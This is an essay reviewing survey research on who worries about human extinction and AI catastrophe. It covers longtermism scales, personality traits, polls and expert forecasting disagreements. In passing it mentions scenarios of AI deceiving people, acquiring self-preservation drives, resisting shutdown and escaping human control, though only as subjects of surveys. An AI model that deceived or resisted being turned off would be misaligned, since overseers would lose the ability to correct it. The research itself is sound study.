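The researchers also tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. They said how likely it would have to be before reducing it became society's top priority, and then answered the same question about extinction. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because it made the scale of extinction more obvious. But it had no significant effect on how people divided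 resources between preventing extinction and five other issues, including healthcare and education.

Another experiment gave half of its 568 American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. They learned to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would cause, and were taught that an unlikely disaster can still deserve priority. The training changed neither their threshold nor how they divided resources, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%. Practising with unlikely events may have made people more comfortable giving small probabilities.

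On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritize the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize preventing extinction), the control group in the city experiment averaged +0.54, while the untrained participants in the training experiment averaged −0.68. That is a gap of about 0.85 standard deviations between two online samples surveyed two months apart. Coleman and colleagues nevertheless suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed.

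The order of the questions may be part of the reason. In the city experiment, people divided resources before estimating how likely extinction was, while in the training experiment they made the estimate first. After writing down a small probability, some of them may have felt that healthcare or education needed the money more.

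## Long-horizon and abstract thinking: the Longtermism Beliefs Scale

Parfit's argument that extinction is uniquely bad only persuades people who care about the distant future. In *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much people care about it. They based their questionnaire, published in a journal in 2025, on three principles of longtermism: consideration (keeping future people in mind), responsibility (accepting a duty to protect them) and efficacy (believing that present actions can improve future lives).

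### Seven statements and four dates

The researchers started with 20 statements, most of them adapted from two popular books on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future* and *The Precipice*. They dropped three and added 11 written by ChatGPT. They gave all 28 to 402 people and kept the seven that best captured what the whole set had in common. These cover:

- acting wisely because today's actions will influence an untold number of people
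- considering the long-term consequences of actions and decisions
- cooperation between generations
- reducing existential risks and promoting sustainable development goals
- keeping coming generations in view as well as the present (the researchers' example of consideration)
- making the long-term future a key moral priority (their example of responsibility)
- being able to steer the long-term future to a better course (their example of efficacy)

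The scale gives one score instead of three because answers to all seven statements are correlated. Someone who cares deeply about people in the year 3000 but thinks nobody can help them could therefore get the same average as someone who is lukewarm about everything.

In this early survey, the average score was about 6 out of 7, which made it hard to tell concerned people from very concerned ones. Most respondents also seemed to be thinking only of the next 100 years. The researchers therefore began specifying dates, at first ranging from 100 to 10,000 years ahead. People who saw the 10,000-year version first scored about as high as people who saw the 100-year version first. Scores fell mainly when people had already rated a nearer date and could compare the two.

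In the final version of the scale, people rate each statement for 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years ahead on one screen, using sliders from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Among about 1,500 people, the average rating fell from 79 for 1,000 years ahead to 66, 58 and 52 for the later dates. Some of this decline may come from the layout, since people who see the four sliders side by side may feel they should give a different answer for each date.

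### Who counts as a longtermist

A "longtermist" in these studies is anyone with high scores, including people who have never heard of the movement. The researchers first required scores above the sample's average for 1,000 years, about 79, and later lowered the cutoff to 75. *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports that just under a quarter of respondents reach 75 for both near and distant generations.

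The cut-off is arbitrary, since 75 is halfway between the midpoint and strong agreement. *Mapping the personality of (exceptional) intergenerational concern* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) also gives two versions of the rule. Its table requires a score above 75 for every date, while its text requires at least 75 for the nearest date and no decline after it. Someone who scores 95 for 1,000 years and 80 for a million years counts as a longtermist under the table's rule but not the text's.

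Turning the score into a label also loses information. In the sample of about 1,500, expansive altruism correlated at .39 with the full score. Longtermists scored 0.63 standard deviations higher on expansive altruism than everyone else, which is equivalent to a correlation of only about .26.

### What goes with a high score

Syropoulos and colleagues gave the final version of the scale to two samples, along with other questionnaires. One of those questionnaires measured consideration of future consequences, which is how much people weigh the later results of what they do now.

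| Correlation with the scale | First sample (542) | Second sample (about 1,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Expansive altruism | .39 | .39 |
| Concern for one's legacy | .36 | .37 |
| Impartial beneficence | .31 | .31 |
| Consideration of future consequences | .23 | .32 |
| Feeling connected to one's future self | .10 | .13 |
| Effectiveness-focus | .15 | not measured |
| Instrumental harm | .01 | not measured |

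People who score high on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale tend to favour impartial beneficence but not instrumental harm. They are only slightly more focused on effectiveness, although that focus strongly distinguishes effective altruists from organ donors. The scale therefore seems to identify generous people with wide sympathies more than people who want to do the most good per dollar.

Agreeing with a statement always raises the score on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, as it does on the expansive altruism scale, because the researchers dropped the reverse-worded statements, which fitted poorly. A habit of agreeing probably explains little of the pattern of correlations, though, since the instrumental harm statements are worded the same way and are almost uncorrelated with longtermism scores. Overlapping content is a bigger problem for the correlation with expansive altruism, because that scale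 includes a statement about people thousands of years from now.

Income, education and age made little difference to scores. Conservatives scored lower, with correlations from −.11 to −.34 across the studies.

### Concern for people alive today

Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, tested the criticism that longtermists neglect people who are alive now. They used the moral expansiveness scale, adding people who will live 100 to 100,000 years from now. Among 693 participants, longtermists gave more moral weight than others to someone living 100,000 years from now (a gap of 0.85 standard deviations), as well as to present-day members of other groups (0.32) and to nature (0.32).

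The gap for other groups was not significant in a later survey of 521 people, but the researchers report finding it again in a survey of 1,166 people. Even longtermists gave less weight to a person living 100,000 years from now than to members of other groups today (1.35 versus 1.74 out of 3).

These results suggest that longtermists don't feel less concern for people alive today, but they don't show what longtermists would do if they had to choose between present and future people. Respondents could express more concern for future people without expressing less for anyone else. Syropoulos and colleagues concede that fewer people might score highly on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale if its statements made such trade-offs explicit. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) also acknowledge that longtermism implies moving resources from the present population to future causes.

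### When agreement has a cost

Mentioning a sacrifice seems to lower agreement. The 521 people also rated how obliged they felt to help future generations even if this meant some sacrifices today. Longtermists averaged 93 out of 100 on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale but 59 on this question. Other people averaged 52 on the scale and 31 on the question.

In one of the experiments on longtermist education, about 1,000 people learned that one of them, chosen at random, would receive $10. Each said how much of it they would give to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that aims to protect humanity's future. People who scored higher on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale offered more (a correlation of .24), but pledging the full $10 cost each person only about one cent in expectation.

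A short lecture clip or reading can also raise scores. In two experiments, Syropoulos and colleagues showed some participants ten minutes of a lecture by William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote *What We Owe the Future*. Viewers scored higher than a control group by 0.43 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second. Reading four pages of his book raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment but had no clear effect on scores in the second, even though the readers offered more to the charity than the control group did.

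Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Either way, a fellowship that used the scale after its introductory reading would partly measure the effect of that reading.

### Personality

In the personality research, longtermists scored higher than other people on open-mindedness (by 0.35 standard deviations in one sample and 0.20 in another) and conscientiousness (0.25 and 0.28). They also scored higher on honesty-humility (0.25), a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. A gap of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen longtermist would outscore a randomly chosen other person about 57% of the time. Open-mindedness here is a broad trait that includes curiosity and imagination, and is different from actively open-minded thinking.

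Longtermists scored about 0.2 lower on short measures of psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Narcissism did not differ significantly. The researchers had expected longtermists to be more narcissistic, because believing that one can shape the distant future takes confidence.

Syropoulos and colleagues then compared five ways of identifying longtermists among 973 people. In one task, people chose between giving various sums to people alive today and giving $75 to people living 1,000 to 1,000,000 years from now. People counted as longtermists if they valued the future recipients more than average and did not value them less as the dates grew more distant. The last three columns show the differences between longtermists and everyone else in standard deviations, with asterisks marking significant differences.

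| Method | Share identified | Open-mindedness | Honesty-humility | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering any of a possible $10 bonus to the Long-Term Future Fund | 55.8% | 0.16* | −0.01 | 0.28* |
| Calling oneself a longtermist after reading a summary | 44.7% | 0.35* | −0.05 | 0.34* |
| Longtermism Beliefs Scale | 23.6% | 0.31* | 0.35* | 0.03 |
| Giving future people at least moderate moral concern | 15.3% | 0.25* | 0.39* | −0.06 |
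| Choosing between present and future recipients | 10.9% | 0.34* | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| All five | 2.5% | 0.73* | 0.49* | 0.01 |

How longtermists are identified affects both how many are counted and what traits they show. People who call themselves longtermists are more narcissistic than others and no higher on honesty-humility, while people who score highly on the scale are less narcissistic and higher on honesty-humility. The researchers suspect that some people donate or adopt the label to look good. Others may be confident that they can make a difference.

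An advertisement for people who want to protect humanity's future works more like the label than the scale, so it could attract somewhat more narcissistic applicants than a questionnaire would. The figures for people who met all five criteria are much less certain because they come from only 25 people.

### Psychological distance and abstract thinking

Psychological distance is how far something seems from one's own here and now. Something can be distant because it is far away in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or seems unlikely. According to construal level theory, people think about distant things more abstractly. For example, someone planning a dinner for tomorrow thinks about what to buy, while someone planning one for next year may think about seeing old friends.

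Most people expect extinction to be far off and unlikely, which makes it distant in at least two ways. If the theory is right, they should think about it abstractly, which could lower or raise their concern. Abstract thinking might make extinction feel unreal. It might also draw attention away from individual victims and towards humanity's future, which could lead more people to Parfit's view.

Schubert and colleagues raised psychological distance as an open question in 2019, but no published study seems to have tested directly whether people who think more abstractly are more concerned about extinction. Schubert and colleagues reminded participants to think about long-term consequences but did not measure how abstractly they thought, so their results don't answer this question.

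Arguments that distance reduces concern about extinction rely largely on an analogy with climate change. *Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) reports that previous research had established a link between psychological distance and climate action, but had explored the role of abstract thinking much less. The link may not hold for extinction. Many people have lived through a flood or heatwave that they associate with climate change, which can make it feel close, but nobody has had a comparable experience of human extinction.

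Construal level theory also has weak support. Keil (2020), in *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project*, announced a large international test of the theory because there were signs that journals had favoured positive results and earlier studies were small, with a median of 48 participants. Calderon, Mac Giolla, Ask and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated four experiments, one for each kind of psychological distance.

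In the original experiment on time, thinking about the distant future made people's answers more abstract by 0.92 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 in the new test. With the original effect, a person thinking about the distant future would give a more abstract answer than a person thinking about the near future about 74% of the time. With the new effect, this would happen about 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

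Calderon and colleagues found even smaller effects for distance in space (0.04) and for unlikely events (0.03). The effect of social distance was the opposite of what the theory predicts (−0.27), but it disappeared when they corrected for a flaw in the answer options. Defenders of the theory reply that many participants were inattentive. Still, the results make it hard to rely on the theory to explain who worries about extinction.

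The evidence on consideration of future consequences is also indirect. People who think ahead score higher on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, which includes a statement about reducing existential risks. But none of the surveys reported both a measure of thinking ahead and questions about extinction itself. Thinking ahead could also have little to do with concern for humanity, since someone who saves carefully for retirement may never think about the distant future.

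### Extinction, climate change and AI

The survey of 402 people is the most direct test of whether longtermist beliefs go with concern about extinction and AI. It took place after the release of ChatGPT. Syropoulos and colleagues report these correlations with the seven-statement scale, again with an asterisk for significant results:

| Correlation with the scale | |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with reasons why extinction would be bad | .43* |
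| Share of world income to spend on reducing the risk | .09 |
| Estimated chance of extinction in the next 100 years | −.09 |
| Likelihood that climate change would be the cause | .25* |
| Likelihood that artificial general intelligence would be the cause | −.08 |
| Rank of climate change among six personal worries | .30* |
| Rank of artificial general intelligence among six personal worries | −.20* |

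High scorers thought extinction would be worse but did not think it was more likely. Scores on the scale had a correlation of −.09 with estimates of the chance of extinction in the next 100 years, which averaged 17.8%. At that correlation, someone one standard deviation above average on the scale would give an estimate about two percentage points lower. The data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −.19 to .01, so a strong positive link is very unlikely in this sample. With all 28 statements included, the correlation was −.12, which was statistically significant.

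In a separate survey of 1,098 people, high scorers were more likely to believe that new laws or technology could solve the main extinction threats (correlations of at least .19). This belief could be part of the reason they expect humanity to survive.

High scorers also don't seem to think the world is more dangerous in general than other people do. In the personality research, Syropoulos and colleagues predicted that longtermists would see it as less safe, but found no significant difference.

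The results for concern about AI are mixed. In the first survey, of 397 people, an early version of the scale correlated .14 with concern about unchecked AI and .20 with concern about climate change. In the second, high scorers ranked AI lower among their worries. In the third, with 903 people, high scorers were more concerned about extinction threats generally, but not about AI.

Part of the negative result in the second survey comes from asking people to rank the threats, because moving climate change up means moving something else down. For each standard deviation increase on the scale, climate change rose by about half a place and AI fell by about 0.3 of a place. The third survey avoided this problem by having people rate each threat separately, and its result suggests that high scorers are neither more nor less worried about AI than others. In their general discussion, Syropoulos and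 colleagues still list AI among the threats that worry high scorers more, but only the first survey supports this.

Many respondents may be thinking of climate change when they rate the seven statements. One statement combines existential risks with sustainable development goals, so a person who cares about carbon emissions and has never thought about AI can strongly agree with it. Splitting the statement in two, or asking people which threats they had in mind, could check this.

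Later research with the scale has often focused on climate change too, including work by Law, Syropoulos and Young (2023). *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) used the scale to study how 771 people deal with climate worries.

No published study appears to have compared scores on the scale with the probability people give to an AI catastrophe. The closest question was about the likely cause if humanity went extinct within 100 years, which doesn't measure how probable people think an AI catastrophe is. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible could still name AI as the most likely cause, and someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% could name nuclear war because they think it is more likely.

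The surveys are also a few years old. The 402 people rated AI the second least likely of six possible causes of extinction, above only supervolcanoes. If people who care about the distant future have since come to see AI as one of the main threats to it, the correlation with AI concern could be higher today.

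## Which members of the public expect an AI catastrophe

People who care most about the distant future don't seem to worry more about AI than others do. But whether someone expects AI to cause a catastrophe could depend on other traits, such as how anxious, religious or trusting they are. Most research on this question measures whether people like AI or worry about it, and very little measures how likely they think a catastrophe is.

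### Dark traits and deceptive AI

In one of the few attempts to link personality with an estimate of catastrophe, psychologists surveyed 325 people about the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They measured perceived risk from narrow AI, which does specific tasks, by asking about dangers the public already worried about. For artificial general intelligence, participants rated the plausibility and estimated the probability of scenarios by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a sufficiently intelligent AI deceives people.

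Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted how risky people thought narrow AI was, even after accounting for the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The psychologists also report a link between the dark traits and views of Bostrom's scenarios among people who said they knew something about machine learning.

The abstract doesn't state whether people with dark traits saw more risk or less. More would make sense, since manipulative people may find it easier to imagine a manipulative machine. Either way, a link within a subgroup needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The results also provide little evidence about altruism, because the Big Five trait closest to it is agreeableness, which includes kindness and cooperation, and an agreeable person may care mainly about friends and neighbours.

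### Who worries about superintelligence

In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). In *Study Report*, Travis M. reports that misinformation ranked first, the gradual handover of control to AI seventh, and superintelligence 13th. The survey defined superintelligence as AI that drastically surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in ways that harm humanity.

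Concern about superintelligence was notably correlated only with spirituality (.20), not with age, gender, education, politics, religiosity or self-rated knowledge of AI. No trait was notably correlated with concern about handing over control to AI.

With 16 concerns and a dozen traits, about ten correlations would be statistically significant by chance alone. The result for spirituality (*p* = .0001) survives a strict correction for this, but its meaning is less clear because people understand "spiritual" in different ways.

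The null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Travis M. lists only correlations stronger than .15. Among the New York students, agreement with effective altruism had a correlation of .15 with finding the AI argument plausible, which would have been too weak to list.

People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between concerns was .48, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) shows a similar pattern among 1,850 people who rated five risks, including job losses, voter manipulation and the existential danger of unchecked AI. The reliability of the scale (.83) implies an average correlation of about .49. Someone who says she fears superintelligence may therefore be uneasy about AI in general, or may tend to choose high numbers.

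### Liberals have become more worried

The Clearer Thinking survey found no link between politics and overall concern about AI, and Travis M. concludes that the issue has not been politicized yet. More recent polling suggests that this is changing. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

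Politicians may be part of the reason, since voters often take cues from those they like. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that left-wing Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Liberals may also distrust AI companies for other reasons, which makes them more willing to believe that the companies' products could cause a catastrophe.

Expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus both correlate with left-wing views. If liberals now worry more about AI, people with these traits may worry more too, even if neither trait has anything to do with AI. The effect would probably be small. Expansive altruism correlated .33 with left-wing views in the original American survey, and the gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about AI corresponds to a correlation of about .17. If politics were the only connection, expansive altruism would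 correlate only about .06 with concern about AI (.33 × .17).

### Disliking AI is different from expecting extinction

Suppose Tom, an illustrator, hates AI because it copies his work, but thinks the idea of it killing everyone is science fiction. His neighbour Priya enjoys using it every day, but thinks there is a 20% chance that a future system will end humanity. Tom would score as more negative on a general questionnaire about attitudes to AI, even though Priya thinks a catastrophe is much more likely.

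In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) measured 159 Americans' fear of the singularity and their general attitudes towards AI. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. People who feared it more tended to have less positive attitudes towards AI, but the correlation was only −.30. The fear questionnaire didn't measure how probable people thought a catastrophe was, and those estimates could be even more weakly related to general attitudes.

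Personality research mostly measures how people feel about AI in general. *Attitudes towards AI* presents a 12-item scale ranging from aversion to enthusiasm. Among 298 respondents, agreeable and younger people were more positive about AI, and those prone to conspiracy beliefs were more negative.

*P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, asked 402 Americans to rate statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Most disagreed, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. The survey did not ask for participants' P(doom), slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe. Neurotic and lonely people had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, while agreeable people and those more at ease with technology had more favourable ones. Neuroticism includes a tendency to worry, so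 neurotic people may expect more things to go wrong whether or not AI is involved.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 Americans in May 2024 about eight concerns, such as robot carers and AI-generated scams, but none about extinction. One of the attitudes that best predicted concern was agreeing that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI, which is already close to a concern about AI.

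The table shows which groups were more negative in four of the surveys:

| Survey | What people rated | More negative | No clear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis M. | Superintelligence | Spiritual people | Gender, education, politics, religiosity |
| Coelho and colleagues | Fear of the singularity | Women | Education, politics, religiosity |
| Palm and colleagues | Eight uses and effects of AI | Women, religious people, people with less trust in science | Education, political party |
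| *P(doom) versus AI optimism* | AI's large-scale impact | Neurotic, lonely and less agreeable people | |

In the singularity survey, a randomly chosen woman was more fearful than a randomly chosen man about 64% of the time. Religiosity had a correlation of .15 with fear, which just missed statistical significance because the sample was small. Among the New York students, religiosity had the same correlation with finding the AI argument plausible. So religious people may be slightly more receptive to the idea of an AI catastrophe, and the "no clear link" in the table is weak evidence against that possibility.

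### Expecting AI's effects and fearing them

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 1,100 people to represent the German population and wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each participant saw 15 randomly chosen statements and rated separately how likely and how risky each one was.

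Openness correlated with expecting these developments to happen (.14) but not significantly with seeing them as risky. People who felt ready to use AI were slightly more likely to expect the developments (.09) but saw less risk in them (−.18). Since the same trait can go with higher expectations and less fear, researchers can't use a general measure of fear to identify who has higher catastrophe estimates.

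The link with openness is based on each person's average across the statements, most of which were about ordinary uses of AI, so it doesn't show that open people expect a catastrophe. They may expect AI to change many things, some of them for the better.

Brauner and colleagues converted all ratings to a scale from −100 to +100:

| Within ten years, AI... | Expected to happen | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
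| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | 39 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 |

On average, people leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI but against expecting AI to destroy humanity. A survey that uses loss of control as a proxy for extinction would therefore overstate how many people expect extinction.

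People rated AI supervising their private lives as riskier than AI destroying humanity, so they can't have been judging only how bad each outcome would be. Many probably gave the destruction of humanity a lower risk rating because they thought it unlikely.

About 230 people must have rated the statement about destroying humanity. The data are public, so anyone could check whether openness predicts that specific expectation. With so few people, a correlation below about .13 would not be statistically significant.

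Asking people whether they agree with a statement can also overstate how many expect a catastrophe. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 47.9% of participants agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", while 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some participants must have agreed with both statements, unless different people answered the two questions. Americans who estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause this century typically said 5%, which few people would call likely.

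### Believing the end is near

Some people may expect an AI catastrophe because they expect the world to end anyway. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues of 1,409 Americans from several religious groups and none. Nearly one in three believed the world would end in their lifetime. Some of them may have meant a religious transformation rather than human extinction.

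Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. One kind was technological and included unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, judged the risks more severe. This held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiracy thinking and religious fundamentalism. People who thought a divine force would cause the end were less willing to support extreme measures to prevent it.

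The link is partly built into the questions, since it would be strange to believe that humans will soon destroy the world but call the main global risks mild. Still, it suggests that some people's answers about AI reflect broader beliefs about how the world will end. Only about 280 people would have read about technological risks, and those risks weren't limited to AI. Nonreligious participants thought the end was further away than religious participants did, so a belief that the end is near is unlikely to explain concern about AI in a largely secular group.

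### How much headlines and arguments change

If a few sentences can change what people believe, traits may matter less than what they have recently read. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether headlines have this effect in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

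According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about catastrophic AI risks increased fears of a catastrophe but didn't displace concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This counts against the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the problems AI already causes. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a survey participant can easily worry about both problems, while a legislature has limited time and may have to choose between them.

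The university's account doesn't give the size or duration of the increase, so the result doesn't show that headlines convince sceptics.

The Clearer Thinking survey included a similar test. About half of its participants read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description. The longer description of superintelligence included a warning that it could end all life on earth if things went wrong. Average concern across the 16 problems was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, which was not a significant difference. Travis M. takes this as evidence that more information doesn't meaningfully raise concern. But with about 200 people in each group, the test could easily miss an effect smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Both groups also read about every problem, so the test measured only the effect of extra detail.

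A longer and more personal argument can have a much larger effect, at least on people who choose to hear it. Kestin and Soares report that the audience at the Harvard event where Soares spoke raised its median estimate of existential risk from AI, if development continued unimpeded, from 50% to 70%. The starting estimate was probably high because people who already thought the risk was high were more likely to attend, although some of the 50% may come from the condition that nobody slows AI down.

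In September 2026, a researcher's resignation post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that month on a poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The questions differ, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

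All the personality surveys described here predate this wave of attention. When few people had heard the argument, those who believed it may have been unusually curious or anxious. Now that most Americans express some concern, the same traits may predict concern less well.

### Do the traits of effective altruists predict the belief?

There is no good evidence that impartial beneficence, expansive altruism, effectiveness-focus, the need for cognition or cognitive reflection predicts which members of the public expect an AI catastrophe. No published survey of the general public appears to report how any of these traits correlates with the probability people give to such a catastrophe.

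The indirect evidence mostly suggests that people who worry about AI differ from effective altruists. Agreeable people, who might be expected to resemble altruists, view AI more favourably. Women are somewhat more worried in several surveys, but the effective altruists in Law and colleagues' study were mostly men. Religious people are also somewhat more worried, but they score slightly lower on effectiveness-focus. Political views are the exception, since liberals now worry more and effective altruists lean left.

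These differences don't show that effective altruists would have low estimates if they had never joined the movement. A lonely person who distrusts technology and a student who has spent a month reading Bostrom can both expect a catastrophe, but for different reasons. The traits that predict the belief in people like the first may not predict it in people like the second.

One more survey would be enough to answer the question properly. Researchers could give members of the public the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and a need for cognition questionnaire, then ask them to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by a fixed date. With about 800 people, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as .10.

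## Do traits explain disagreement about AI risk among experts and insiders?

AI experts disagree widely about how dangerous the technology is, even though they have had more chance than most people to hear why it might be. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

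Estimates of AI risk can differ because people know different evidence, have different priors (the probabilities they would give before looking at the evidence), or have different values or temperaments. Values shouldn't change a probability, but they can influence what people read, whom they trust and which conclusions they accept easily.

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors can't disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. Suppose two people see the same evidence, which is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. If one initially puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 20%, correct reasoning takes them to about 0.5% and 56%.

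### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. The respondents rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said how well they knew several concepts from AI safety research.

The answers formed two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophes. Field linked beliefs with correlations as low as .25, so many experts probably hold some views from each cluster.

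| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The survey asked experts about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −.23).

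That correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and a few people could have produced it. The published percentages and averages imply that the sample included only seven or eight identified safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. They know the concept from their work, and they strongly reject the claim that the risks are overstated. If they scored two standard deviations above everyone else on familiarity, they alone would produce a correlation of about −.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other experts.

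People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. To test whether reading changes opinions, Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed after any of them. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, and reading for under five minutes is a weak test of what years of study might do.

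Some of the apparent disagreement is about emphasis. Although 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. An expert can think the usual estimates are too high and still think the risk deserves serious work.

Field did not measure personality, moral values or priors. The survey can therefore show that familiarity is correlated with concern, but not whether a third characteristic, such as enjoying abstract argument, causes both.

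### Forecasters who studied each other's arguments

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, estimated the risks from the main threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly brought the two groups closer.

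Experts also estimated a higher risk of extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats than superforecasters did, though the gap was much larger for AI. Part of the disagreement may therefore not be specific to AI. People who expect disasters may be more likely to choose a career studying them, or that work may raise their estimates.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Many were recommended by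 staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in effective altruism.

The organisers chose both groups for their beliefs, which is direct selection. This suits a study of how people argue, but it makes any comparison of the groups' traits hard to interpret. A difference in traits could reflect how superforecasters differ from people with contacts in effective altruism, regardless of their views on AI.

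Over eight weeks, the participants debated online and in one-to-one calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. These are the median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
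| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

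Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to the public and political response to AI that spring rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain much of the remaining gap. This seems to conflict with Field's view that unfamiliarity drives scepticism. But the sceptics had kept their estimates below 1% through an earlier tournament, so people who are easily persuaded by the arguments were less likely to qualify. Explaining the arguments might still change the minds of researchers who have never heard them.

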